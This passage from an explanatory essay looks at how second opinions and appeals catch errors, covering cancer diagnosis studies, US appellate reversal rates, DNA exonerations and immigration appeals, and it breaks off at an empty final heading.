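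*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications and found rates of disagreement between first and second opinions from 5% to 69%. The rate depends a lot on who requests the second opinion. Among 684 men with prostate cancer, second opinions changed the diagnosis for 41% when a urologist had requested them and 25% when the patient had. The figures can also be too low because some disagreements never reach the patient. In interviews, Dutch cancer specialists described keeping quiet about minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

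### What happened to the patients afterwards

Jahanzeb found little research on patients' long-term outcomes, but a large Dutch study of bladder cancer checked many of the changed diagnoses against what doctors learned later. Patients with invasive bladder cancer often have a PET/CT scan at a local hospital to help show whether the cancer has spread. If they then go to a specialist centre for treatment, an expert there rereads the scan. Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT*, followed this process at two specialist centres for 600 patients from 45 hospitals. The centres reread these scans routinely, so nobody had picked them out as doubtful.

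The experts changed the cancer's stage in a way that could affect treatment in 33 patients, or 5.5%. Tissue samples or the later course of the disease provided evidence on 25 of these changes and supported the expert in 20. If the local reader was right in the other five, the second reading corrected 20 errors and introduced five, a net gain of 15 correct stagings in 600 patients, or 2.5 percentage points. The eight unresolved cases could lower that gain to 1.2 points or raise it to 3.8.

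Lijnen and colleagues warn against treating this as a test of accuracy, and the follow-up does have limitations. They did not check the 567 scans on which the readers agreed about stage, so the follow-up omits errors that both readers made and cannot give a catch rate. The experts had also read the local report before they looked at the scan. Treatment can make a correct reading look wrong. If an expert correctly decides that cancer has reached a lymph node, chemotherapy may clear the node before the surgeon removes it. Still, a ratio of four to one is fairly good evidence that these changes were mostly corrections.

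Treatment recommendations changed for 22 patients, or about one for every 27 scans reread. Lijnen and colleagues doubt that this justifies rereading every scan and suggest focusing on patients whose first report mentions suspicious lymph nodes. Among patients with suspected spread to nearby nodes but no further, the experts changed the stage in 10% of cases.

### A panel of experts as the answer key

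Researchers need a reference diagnosis for each case to score every decision, including those on which two doctors agree. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), a panel of three internationally recognised breast pathologists supplied these diagnoses. They examined 240 biopsies separately, then settled their differences in day-long meetings. They sorted the biopsies into four categories of increasing seriousness: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive cancer.

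The researchers then recruited 115 practising pathologists from eight US states. Each examined 60 of the biopsies, one slide per biopsy, without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. They agreed with the panel on 75.3% of their 6,900 readings, but agreement varied enormously by category:

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose a more serious category | Chose a less serious category | Panel members' own first readings agreed |
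|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The consensus diagnoses used as the answer key are themselves opinions, and the three experts were unanimous on only 75% of the biopsies before they met. The experts' own figures in the last column are also inflated, because each of them helped to write the consensus. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence shows the panel's categories predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do.

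The researchers tested whether their results depended on the answer key. On 17 biopsies, the experts had initially been split and the participants' most common diagnosis differed from the panel's final one. Using the participants' diagnosis for those biopsies changed the results little. But they made up only 7% of the set, so the change could have moved the overall figure by at most about seven points, and it replaced one consensus with another.

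Following the women instead would not have settled the question. Surgeons often remove the suspicious tissue and doctors watch the patient more closely, which changes the course of the disease researchers would want to observe. Most pathologists might also agree on what a slide looks like and still disagree about what to call it. Breast tissue varies continuously from normal to invasive cancer, but treatment depends on categories, as noted in an editorial quoted by the laboratory magazine CLP. Near a boundary, a "wrong" diagnosis may mean little more than that the pathologist drew the line in a different place from the panel. The difference still affects care, since a woman diagnosed with atypia may be offered extra scans or preventive drugs.

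Skin pathology has the same difficulty. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), an expert panel changed 118 of 792 diagnoses that local pathologists had made in ordinary care. The experts had all independently given the same answer in only 11 of the 118, so counting all 118 as local errors would include 107 cases on which the experts initially disagreed. The review *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) found that researchers who use expert panels frequently leave out key details of how the panel worked. Readers therefore often can't judge how much such disagreement matters in a given study.

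### Twelve rules for asking a second pathologist

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the same 6,900 readings to simulate what would have happened if the pathologists had asked each other for second opinions. It took every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same slide, in every order, which produced more than five million combinations. The first pathologist's reading stood unless a rule called for a second. If the first two readings agreed, that was the diagnosis. If they differed, a third was used and the majority decided. If all three differed, the diagnosis was the middle category.

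Under the simplest rule, every biopsy got a second opinion. Eight other rules required one only in certain cases. Three of these depended on the first diagnosis, two on whether the first pathologist found the case borderline or difficult, and three on whether the pathologist wanted a second opinion, laboratory policy required one, or either of these applied. Another three rules gave every biopsy a second opinion but varied the pathologists' experience. "High-volume" pathologists read at least ten breast biopsies a week.

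| Who decides | Readings that differ from the panel's |
|---|---|
| One pathologist | 24.7% |
| Second opinion on every biopsy | 18.1% |
| Second opinion if wanted or required | 19.2% |
| Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| One high-volume pathologist | 21.5% |
| Second opinion on every biopsy, all high-volume | 14.3% |

The six selective rules not shown in the table had rates between 19.2% and 23.9%, and each improved on a single reading by more than chance would explain. The largest improvement came when a low-volume pathologist made the first diagnosis and high-volume colleagues gave the other opinions. Low-volume pathologists working alone differed from the panel 26.4% of the time.

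Checking only diagnoses of invasive cancer lowered the overall error rate by just 0.8 percentage points. Pathologists made 720 such diagnoses, and the panel disagreed with 83 of them. Even correcting all 83 would have lowered the rate by only 1.2 points. The rule also could not catch the 26 readings in which a pathologist had missed an invasive cancer.

Yet American laboratories require this check more often than any other. The requirement is defensible, because a false diagnosis of invasive cancer is a serious mistake, and 21 of the 83 were biopsies that the panel considered benign. But leaving aside what their laboratories require, pathologists wanted a second opinion on 66% of the biopsies they diagnosed as atypia and only 20% of those they diagnosed as invasive cancer, according to *Characteristics associated with requests by pathologists*.

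A broader rule, which called for a second opinion on any diagnosis of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer, cut false alarms on benign biopsies from 12.9% to 6.0%. Most of the 1.6 million breast biopsies in the US each year are benign, so this could spare many women unnecessary worry and treatment. However, a laboratory that never rechecks benign diagnoses will miss cases where a pathologist called a biopsy benign but the panel put it in a more serious category. These cases made up half of all the errors in the test (855 of 1,706).

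Getting a second opinion only when the first pathologist had doubts or policy required it raised accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 6.6 points for getting one on every reading. Pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their readings, and those readings contained just over half of the errors. They evidently have some idea of when they might be wrong, much as Shavell supposed litigants do. But second opinions also improved accuracy on the slides that pathologists were content to diagnose alone, where nearly half of the errors occurred.

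Under every rule, more than 34% of atypia readings still differed from the panel's, down from 52.2%. Voting helped even though the average pathologist chose the panel's answer less than half the time, because the categories have an order and people err in both directions. If one pathologist sees a benign biopsy, another sees atypia and a third sees DCIS, the middle answer is atypia. Voting can't help when most of the three lean toward the less serious diagnosis, and calling atypia benign was by far the most common error in the test. Across all biopsies, second opinions removed about 39% of the readings that were too serious but only 18% of those that were not serious enough.

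The test set contained far more atypia than an ordinary laboratory sees, so none of the overall percentages would apply to everyday work. Second opinions made the diagnosis depend less on which pathologist got the slide. Two pathologists reading the same slide agreed 70.4% of the time, and two diagnoses that each included second opinions agreed 79.3% of the time. This comparison doesn't depend on the panel's view of the correct diagnosis.

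These simulated colleagues never saw each other's answers, whereas real ones often do. Only about half of pathologists say they usually hide their own diagnosis when they ask for a second opinion. Some of the same researchers later used skin biopsies to test how seeing the first diagnosis affects the second. According to the University of Washington, 149 pathologists read a set of slides and then, a little over a year later, read the same slides again without being told they were the same. Seeing another doctor's diagnosis pulled pathologists away from their own earlier readings, sometimes when those readings had been correct. Elmore told UCLA Health that doctors should not see the first opinion if the goal is an independent one. A pathologist can also be swayed from a wrong answer to a right one, so the pull doesn't necessarily lower accuracy overall. But laboratories that show the first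 diagnosis shouldn't count on the gains in the simulation.

### When several doctors beat the best one

In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied whether combining doctors' independent judgments could improve on the best doctor's diagnoses, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They combined the judgments either by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis. The second rule also works for two doctors who disagree. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, a group could outperform its best member under either rule only if the doctors were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the combined judgments were worse than the best doctor's alone.

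Suppose the best doctor is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and two equally good colleagues join in for a majority vote, with all three judging independently. The colleagues change the outcome only when they both disagree with the best doctor, which sometimes corrects a mistake and sometimes overturns a correct diagnosis.

| Each colleague's accuracy | Mistakes rescued | Correct diagnoses outvoted | Accuracy of the vote |
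|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 86.8% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 92.8% |

The two colleagues act as a second layer. Their catch rate is the chance that both are right, and their false overturn rate is the chance that both are wrong. If the best doctor errs 10% of the time, the break-even ratio of catch rate to false overturn rate is again nine, so each colleague has to be right more than three times as often as wrong. The colleagues can therefore be noticeably less accurate than the best doctor and still help, provided each is right more than 75% of the time.

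High- and low-volume pathologists in the breast biopsy test were well within this range, agreeing with the panel 78.5% and 73.6% of the time, respectively. With two categories and independent errors, two colleagues would each have needed an accuracy of only about 66% to improve on a high-volume pathologist. The real test had four categories and some shared errors, but the gap in skill was small enough that it isn't surprising pooling helped.

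Beating the best doctor is also a demanding standard, because patients and hospitals often don't know which doctor is best. In the top row of the table, a patient assigned to one of the three doctors at random would have a 77% chance of a correct diagnosis, and even this badly matched group would raise that by ten percentage points. Pooling also makes the choice of doctor matter less. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, found that combining five experts' decisions roughly halved the variation in sensitivity in breast and skin cancer diagnosis.

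To form well-matched groups, hospitals need some measure of each doctor's accuracy, but many have no record of whose diagnoses turned out to be right. In another paper, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues show that doctors who agree more often with other doctors tend to be more accurate, so a hospital could use agreement as a substitute measure on yes-or-no questions. This relies on the other doctors usually being right. A pathologist who correctly recognised a lesion that most others misread would appear to be one of the less accurate members of the group.

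## Criminal and civil appeals: reversal rates and the DNA exonerations

A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but courts seldom get such clear evidence about a verdict. When appeals judges overturn a conviction, they usually leave open whether the defendant committed the crime. DNA testing has answered that question for a small group of American prisoners. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examines how appeals judges had handled these prisoners' cases before the DNA testing. Interpreting its results requires knowing what appeals judges do and how often they reverse decisions.

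### What appeals judges review

A trial court hears the witnesses and decides what happened. Appeals judges work from the trial record. Halberstam explains in *Trial and Error* (2015) that American appeals courts take the facts as given but do not defer to the trial court's interpretation of the law. A standard of review is the rule for how closely an appeals court examines each kind of question.

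Appeals judges decide questions of law, such as what a statute means, for themselves. They defer to the trial judge's findings of fact unless a finding is "clearly erroneous". Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), a convicted defendant who argues that the evidence was too thin must show that no rational juror could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, even on the reading of the evidence that most favours the prosecution. An appeals judge who thinks the jury got it wrong must therefore usually let the verdict stand.

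Under the harmless error rule, appeal judges also uphold a conviction despite a legal mistake at trial if the mistake made no difference. When the mistake violated a constitutional right, the prosecution normally has to show beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the verdict. For some complaints the burden is on the defendant. A defendant who claims that their lawyer was incompetent, for example, must show a reasonable probability that the trial would otherwise have ended differently. Either way, a mistake is less likely to have mattered if the prosecution's case was strong, so the judges have to estimate how guilty the defendant looks from the rest of the evidence, even though they are not supposed to retry the case.

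Davies (1982), in *Affirmed*, studied criminal appeals in a California appeals court and interviewed its judges. They reversed a conviction in only about 5% of appeals. Most of the rules the judges said guided them were rules for upholding convictions, including harmless error and the "substantial evidence" rule, which upholds a verdict if the record contains enough evidence to support it. The crimes were serious, and there seemed to be little doubt about who committed them. Davies concluded that this kind of review is narrower than its usual label of "error correction" implies.

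### How often they reverse

A reversal rate depends on what counts as a reversal and which appeals are included in the total. American state courts resolved about 69,000 criminal appeals in 2010, according to *Criminal Appeals in State Courts* (Waters, Gallegos and colleagues, 2015). Judges changed some part of the trial court's decision in 12% of them. But courts never ruled on the merits of more than a third of the appeals, mostly because judges dismissed them or declined to hear them. Among the rest, the rate was 19%. Both figures include small corrections to a sentence.

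Newman (1992), in *A Study of Appellate Reversals*, found an even wider spread within one court. Newman, a judge on the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reviewed two years of its decisions on trial-court rulings, 2,025 in all. The judges had altered the lower court's judgment in some way in 24%, twice the official figure of 12%. The official count uses cases rather than opinions and includes appeals from government agencies, but he could not explain the whole gap. In criminal appeals, the judges altered 19% of judgments but threw out a conviction on at least one count in only 7%. They reversed in 46% of their published opinions and 3% of their short unpublished orders, so the published opinions alone make reversal look much more common than it was.

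The rate also depends on who appeals and who decides which appeals to hear. *State Criminal Appeals Revealed* (Heise, King and Heise, 2017) uses the same 2010 survey of state courts to separate felony defendants' first appeals, which courts in most states must hear, from later requests to a top court that can refuse. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2015) follows 8,872 completed civil trials, which led to 646 concluded appeals.

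| Who appealed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted defendants, first appeal | 14.9% | Heise and colleagues |
| Convicted defendants, all requests to a top court | 2.8% | Heise and colleagues |
| Convicted defendants, requests the top court agreed to hear | 44.9% | Heise and colleagues |
| Prosecutors, to an intermediate appeals court | 38% | Waters and colleagues |
| Plaintiffs, after a civil trial | 21% | Eisenberg and Heise |
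| Defendants, after a civil trial | 40.9% | Eisenberg and Heise |

The second and third rows describe the same top courts, which agreed to hear 89 of 1,425 requests and granted the defendant some relief in 40. A California Supreme Court judge told Davies that the court took a case only if the result was wrong or the lower court's language was too bad to leave on the books. A court that chooses its cases this way will reverse many of them, however good the lower courts are.

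Prosecutors can be choosy as well. They brought fewer than 1,300 of the roughly 50,000 appeals that intermediate courts resolved. Convicted defendants usually have a lawyer at public expense and may be facing years in prison, so they have little reason not to try. In 11% of the first appeals that Heise and colleagues examined, the defendant's own lawyer filed a statement of the kind used when there is no good argument to make. (Defendants still won something in 4% of those.)

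Selection could explain the civil figures too. Waters (2007) reported in *Civil Trials on Appeal* that losers appealed only about 15% of civil trials in 46 large counties in 2001. If losing defendants appeal only when they have a strong argument and losing plaintiffs appeal more readily, defendants will win more often on appeal even if trial courts treat both sides equally. Appeals judges may also be more suspicious of verdicts for plaintiffs, perhaps because they distrust juries. Eisenberg and Heise found some support for both explanations. They also found that appeals judges reversed 33.1% of the jury trials that reached them and 25% of the trials that a judge had decided alone, even though lawyers are usually advised that challenges to a jury's findings rarely succeed.

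### What a high or low rate could mean

At a workshop for judges, a trial judge told Newman that the federal reversal rate of about 14% showed that something was seriously wrong. Either trial judges were making too many errors or appeals judges were overturning too many sound decisions. Newman answered that 14% might just as well mean that both groups were doing fine. He suggested that a high rate might mean trial judges were doing their jobs badly, and a low rate might mean appeals judges were. The formula for the reversal rate supports his main point, since excellent and useless second layers of review can produce the same rate. But Newman, who admitted that he was speaking from the appeals bench, left out the trial judge's other explanation, that a high rate can also mean the appeals judges are at fault.

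Most of the reversals he examined concerned debatable points of law or gaps that the trial court had to fill, such as missing findings. Only about 30 of some 500 grounds for reversal involved rejecting a trial court's or jury's assessment of the facts. The legal disagreements are hard to score for accuracy. When two competent judges read an ambiguous statute differently, the higher court's reading becomes law because of that court's rank, and no later discovery will show that it was mistaken.

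Halberstam tried to get around this by inferring the quality of decisions from reversal rates. The top courts of American states have five, seven or nine judges. Those with five reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed. Courts with seven were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to reverse, and courts with nine were another 9 to 10 points more likely. Within a court, each extra judge on a panel added about 2 points to the reversal rate. Halberstam concludes that larger panels probably make worse decisions.

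The argument assumes that top courts are right more often than not and that cases do not differ systematically with panel size. Since these courts reverse less than half the time, most of the decisions they review must have been right. A panel that tossed a coin would reverse 50% of the decisions it reviewed, so a panel's reversal rate rises towards 50% as it becomes less accurate. Under these assumptions, a higher reversal rate means that the panel is making more mistakes.

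This argument holds only if a panel is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, so that one that catches more errors also overturns fewer correct rulings. Without that assumption, the opposite conclusion can be true, because larger panels might reverse more decisions by catching more errors. Suppose 30% of the decisions under review are wrong and the panel overturns 10% of the correct ones. If extra judges raise the share of wrong decisions overturned from 50% to 70% and change nothing else, the reversal rate rises from 22% to 28%, and the share of cases that end correctly rises from 78% to 84%.

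### The first 200 people cleared by DNA

Garrett's study, unlike these, examined verdicts that later evidence had shown to be wrong. Between 1989 and April 2007, DNA testing after conviction cleared 200 people in the United States. The count includes only people who also had their conviction thrown out by a court or received a pardon from an official such as a state governor. Nearly all had been convicted of rape, murder or both, and all but nine had gone to trial. Eyewitnesses had testified against 79% of them, and 16% had falsely confessed.

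Garrett found at least one written decision from an appeal or a later challenge for 133 of the 200. An American prisoner can appeal directly, then ask the state courts to review the conviction again, and then ask a federal court to decide whether the imprisonment is lawful (a habeas corpus petition). Garrett recorded what each of the 133 had argued before DNA testing cleared them and how the judges had responded. He counted a reversal only if a court ordered a new trial and no higher court overturned that order.

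He also built a comparison group. For each of the 121 exonerees who had not been sentenced to death, he searched a legal database for someone convicted of the same crime in the same state, with a decision reported in the same year but no DNA test. He took the first case that fitted and only then checked whether a court had reversed the conviction. Ronnie Bullock, for example, got 60 years for raping a nine-year-old girl in Chicago. His match was Daniel Holland, who also got 60 years in Illinois for rape and kidnapping.

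| | Exonerees | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All with written decisions | 18 of 133 reversed (14%) | – |
| Sentenced to death | 7 of 12 (58%) | – |
| All others | 11 of 121 (9%) | 12 of 121 (10%) |

The overall reversal rate of 14% is misleading, because courts scrutinise death penalty cases far more heavily than others. James Liebman and colleagues had already found serious errors in the conviction or the sentence in 68% of American death penalty cases between 1973 and 1995, so Garrett did not compare the 12 exonerees who had been sentenced to death with a matched group. The other exonerees won reversals no more often than convicts in similar cases.

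The exonerees' arguments about the evidence mostly failed. Twenty-nine of the 133 complained that police had steered an eyewitness towards them, and none won on that ground. Sixty argued that the evidence was too weak to support a conviction, and one succeeded. In half of the 133 cases, a court remarked on the prisoner's guilt. In 13 cases (10%), including Bullock's, judges described the evidence against the exoneree with words such as "overwhelming", and they did the same in 8% of the comparison group.

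Garrett also concluded that rape and murder trials may be unusually prone to error, because a reversal rate of 9% or 10% is far above the 1% to 2% found in earlier studies. But those lower rates come from challenges made after the direct appeal, while 8 of his 11 reversals outside death penalty cases came on direct appeal, where defendants generally do better. Newer national figures also don't fit his conclusion well. Heise and colleagues report that defendants won something in 14.1% of first appeals in murder and voluntary manslaughter cases and 16.7% in sex offence cases, against 14.9% overall. Because they count any change in the defendant's favour as a win, new trials could still be more common in cases of serious crime.

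### Could the judges tell who was innocent?

There are several reasons not to take the 9% and 10% figures at face value. They would mean that judges overturn 9% of wrongful convictions and roughly 10% of correct ones, so appeals would separate the innocent from the guilty about as well as overturning convictions at random.

Garrett acknowledges that some people in the comparison group may have been innocent, but this would have little effect on the comparison. He cites an estimate that 3.3% to 5% of convictions were wrongful in death penalty cases involving rape and murder in the 1980s. If 5% of the comparison group were innocent, and judges reversed innocent people's convictions three times as often as guilty people's, the group's reversal rate would be only a tenth higher than if everyone in it were guilty. The exonerees' reversal rate would still be clearly higher than the group's.

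The small sample is a bigger worry, because with 121 people in each group, chance could easily hide a true advantage of five or six percentage points for the innocent. Given a base rate of around 10%, an advantage that large would mean appeals courts had a substantial ability to spot wrongful convictions.

The most serious problem is that the list of exonerees leaves out innocent people who won an appeal and then went free because a new jury acquitted them or the prosecutor dropped the case. They had no need of a DNA test. The comparison group does include people whose appeals led to their release. If two-thirds of innocent people who win a new trial go free without DNA evidence, the 11 reversals in the table are only a third of the actual 33, and the true reversal rate for innocent people is 33 out of 143, or 23%. Nobody knows the real fraction. Garrett says that he studied known failures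 and cannot tell how many innocent people the courts released.

Other differences between the groups should have helped the exonerees. They were about twice as likely as the comparison group to pursue further challenges after their direct appeals, so they had more chances to win. More of the comparison cases also involved rape by an acquaintance, where the dispute is usually about consent and the defendant can hardly claim mistaken identity. These differences make the exonerees' low success rate slightly stronger evidence, but they are too small to offset the absence of winners from their group.

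The judges' job was not to decide who was guilty, so even a reliable finding that the two groups fared equally would not show that they did it badly. Overturning a guilty person's conviction after an unfair trial is legally correct. Innocent prisoners also had few ways to argue their innocence in court. Sixteen of the 133 asked for a new trial because of newly discovered evidence, and five argued that the Constitution forbids punishing an innocent person, but all of them lost. Most of the prisoners had no new evidence until a laboratory tested the DNA, so the judges had to rely on the trial record, which included testimony from the same confident but mistaken witness who had convinced the jury.

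Judges commented on the weakness of the prosecution's case in about half of the 18 reversals, and judges who would have granted relief made similar comments in 19 dissents. But judges ordered new trials because of unreliable evidence in 7 of the 11 reversals for exonerees and 6 of the 12 in the comparison group, so there is no clear sign that they did this more often for the innocent.

The harmless error rulings are probably the best evidence of a weakness in the courts' reasoning. For 21 of the 133, judges found an error at trial but upheld the conviction because they thought the error had made no difference. In Larry Holdren's case, a prosecution expert gave false testimony about hairs. A federal appeals court called this harmless at most, although an early DNA test had already contradicted the expert. These rulings may not all have been wrong, because the legal question is whether the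 error affected the verdict, and a jury that believed a mistaken eyewitness might have convicted an innocent person anyway. But judges who excuse an error because the evidence of guilt looks strong are relying on evidence that these cases show to be unreliable.

Winning an appeal did not always help. Of the 18 exonerees who won new trials, 12 had been tried and convicted again, two of them twice, before DNA testing freed them. A new jury comes closer to a fresh second judgment than an appeal does, but it often hears much of the same evidence. (Since people acquitted at a retrial are missing from the data, these 12 do not show how often second juries get it wrong.)

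Higher courts also undid some correct reversals. Courts threw out the convictions of 25 exonerees at some point, but in seven of those cases a higher court overturned the ruling. A federal judge granted relief to Willie Jackson in 1996 because his lawyer had failed to hire an expert to challenge the bite-mark evidence, and because Jackson's brother had confessed to the crime. The appeals court reversed that decision the next year without issuing an opinion. In 2006, DNA testing cleared Jackson and matched his brother.

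## US immigration appeals: selective review and overloaded judges

Unlike most convicted defendants, people facing deportation from the United States have to find and pay for their own lawyer, and only 33% had one in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). This matters for accuracy because people without lawyers seldom appeal, so few of their cases are reviewed.

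### From immigration judge to federal court

An immigration judge makes the first decision in a deportation case. Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice and are not part of the independent judiciary. People whom the government wants to deport can ask to stay, for example by applying for asylum, which requires them to show a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group.

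The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which also belongs to the Department of Justice. One Board member usually decides the appeal alone. That member can uphold the decision without giving reasons, write a short order, or pass a difficult case to a panel of three. The Board can rarely find facts itself, so when it thinks an immigration judge went wrong, it often has to send the case back to the judge. If the Board upholds a deportation order, the immigrant has another 30 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it, but the government can't ask for such a review when it loses.

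First decisions in asylum cases vary widely from judge to judge. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) covers asylum decisions from every level of the system, including 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Colombians who applied in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above or below the court's average.

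Clerks assign cases to judges at random, so these two judges should have seen much the same mix of claims. Suppose half of the claims were valid. The first judge must then have wrongly refused at least 45% of applicants, and the second must have wrongly accepted at least 38%. Whatever the true share of valid claims, the two judges' error rates add up to at least 83%. (They were the extremes, and most pairs of judges would have been much closer.)

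This calculation assumes that each claim has one right answer, which is doubtful when the test is as vague as a "well-founded fear". It also assumes that similar people present similar cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that an applicant's chances depended heavily on the quality of their lawyer, and the choice of judge can affect whether an applicant finds a lawyer.

### Why harsh judges are not reversed more often

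One job of an appeals body is to narrow gaps like the one in Miami. Hausman's *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (2016) examined whether the Board does this, using an internal government database to follow more than two million cases from the early 1990s to 2014. It looked only at people the government never detained during their case. Some immigration judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, but the Board was no more likely to reverse them, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015).

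Hausman's explanation is that harsh judges are also impatient. In some courts, a case before an impatient judge ends months or years sooner than it would before a colleague. Lawyers cost thousands of dollars, and an immigrant may need a long time to raise the money or find a cheaper one. People whose cases end quickly may therefore never find a lawyer, and so never appeal.

An invented example shows how this could hide a large difference between judges. Two judges each hear the cases of 1,000 similar people. The lenient judge orders 200 of them deported. Half of those 200 have lawyers and appeal, and the Board reverses ten of the orders. The harsh judge orders 600 deported, but the extra 400 are people who would have found a lawyer and stayed if they had come before the lenient judge. None of them appeals, so the harsh judge also has 100 appeals and ten reversals. Both judges have a reversal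 rate of 10% because the Board never reviews the extra 400 orders.

Shavell argued that appeals are a cheap way to correct mistakes because losers know when a court has made one. This works only if losers can recognise a legal error and act on what they know. An asylum seeker without a lawyer may be sure that the decision was wrong but not know how to challenge it.

Getting more of these people to appeal might not be enough. If someone ran out of time to apply for asylum because a judge refused to postpone the hearing, the deportation order could still be legally correct on the record the judge had. To address this, Hausman would most like the government to provide lawyers, but he also proposes making applications easier to file, changing the standard the Board uses to review refusals to postpone, and having the Board check a random sample of those refusals. A random sample would avoid the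 selection effect, since no one would need to appeal.

Equal reversal rates could have other causes. If the Board couldn't tell good orders from bad ones, or deferred to almost everything immigration judges did, harsh and lenient judges would have similar reversal rates even if everyone appealed. Hausman's findings about speed and lawyers are good evidence that selection contributes, but they don't show how well the Board handles the appeals it receives.

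### The 2002 speed-up and the courts it flooded

New appeals and motions at the Board rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1984 to more than 28,000 in 1998. Starting in 1999, single members could uphold some decisions without an opinion. This history comes from *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), published by the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the part of the Department of Justice that runs both the immigration courts and the Board.

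In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases. The next month, the Board extended the faster procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals, and one member, rather than three, normally decided each case. A regulation that August required members to uphold a decision without an opinion whenever the case met certain conditions.

The Board of Immigration Appeals almost immediately doubled its output. More of its decisions upheld deportation, more than half came without an explanation, and a larger share of the people who lost went to federal court. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) used the resulting surge in court cases to study how overwork affects federal appeals judges.

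Federal judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads made them more deferential to trial courts. This was hard to test because the quality of appeals usually changes as their number grows.

The 2002 flood offered a way round this problem. About three-quarters of the immigrants involved had gone through immigration courts in areas covered by two federal appeals courts, the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth Circuit (California and other western states). Total caseloads in these two circuits rose by more than 40%, while those elsewhere changed far less. Huang set aside the immigration cases and studied civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, injuries and copyright. He left out criminal and prisoner cases because changes in federal law were affecting them at the time. Immigration appeals go straight from the Board to the appeals courts, so the flood could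 not have changed the civil cases by crowding the trial courts first.

Huang counted a decision as a reversal if it reversed or remanded at least part of a trial court's ruling. From 1999 to 2001, reversals made up about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. He estimated that three years into the surge in immigration appeals, the extra work had lowered the rate by about four percentage points in each circuit, or roughly a third. The rate in the other circuits stayed fairly flat.

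| Civil appeals included | Fall in Second Circuit | Fall in Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 points | 3.9–4.2 points |
| Both sides had lawyers | 4.8–5.1 points | 4.5–4.7 points |
| Both sides had lawyers, federal government not involved | 6.0–6.7 points | 3.6–4.0 points |

The ranges come from different assumptions about how long the flood took to affect the judges' work. The last row deals with the possibility that government lawyers did worse or better in civil cases because their offices had moved them to immigration work. When Huang also assumed that reversal rates in the two circuits would have kept rising as they had just before the flood, the estimated fall for all civil appeals increased to between 5.1 and 5.4 points.

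Only two circuits were flooded, so something else that happened in both could still explain the result. Huang therefore looked at an earlier shortage of judges in the Second Circuit. Judges began leaving in 1996, and by spring 1998 five of the court's 13 seats were empty because the Senate was not confirming replacements. The chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and rebounded after the Senate filled four of them later that year.

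Politics doesn't easily explain this pattern. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees, and President Clinton, a Democrat, appointed all the new ones. The court became more Democratic both when reversals fell and when they recovered. The number of civil appeals changed little during either crisis, which suggests that most litigants never noticed that their chances had changed.

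### Does a busier court make more mistakes?

Huang warns against concluding that a third of the errors these courts used to correct now went uncorrected. An appellate judge's main advantage over the trial court may be having more time to think, and a surge in cases takes that time away. Judges who know they are rushed may be right to let more decisions stand, and making them intervene as often as before could introduce errors.

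Suppose that in quieter years, an appeals court hears 1,000 civil appeals, corrects 60 wrong decisions and reverses 40 right ones. It reverses 10% of decisions and raises the number of correct outcomes by 20. When immigration appeals surge, its reversal rate for the same number of civil appeals falls to 6%. If the judges now reverse only the clearest mistakes, they might correct 40 wrong decisions and reverse 20 right ones, which leaves the gain at 20. If they are reversing less carefully as well as less often, they might correct 30 and wrongly reverse 30, which leaves no gain. The reversal rate is 6% in both cases, so Huang's data would look the same.

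The judges he quotes describe both possibilities. Calvert Magruder thought appeals judges may be more likely to be right mainly because they have more time for "reflection and study". That would make it sensible to defer more when time is short. Ruggero Aldisert worried that busy judges uphold some decisions because a reversal requires a carefully researched opinion. Deferring for that reason would leave some easily corrected errors in place.

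An overworked circuit can also apply a standard of review more leniently than other circuits while stating it in the same words. The Supreme Court would probably miss this divergence because it mostly looks for circuits that disagree openly about the law. Huang recommends matching the number of judges in each circuit to its workload. He argues that if the overloaded circuits had to reverse as often as the others without getting more judges, outcomes might become more uniform but less accurate.

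### Experience with asylum cases

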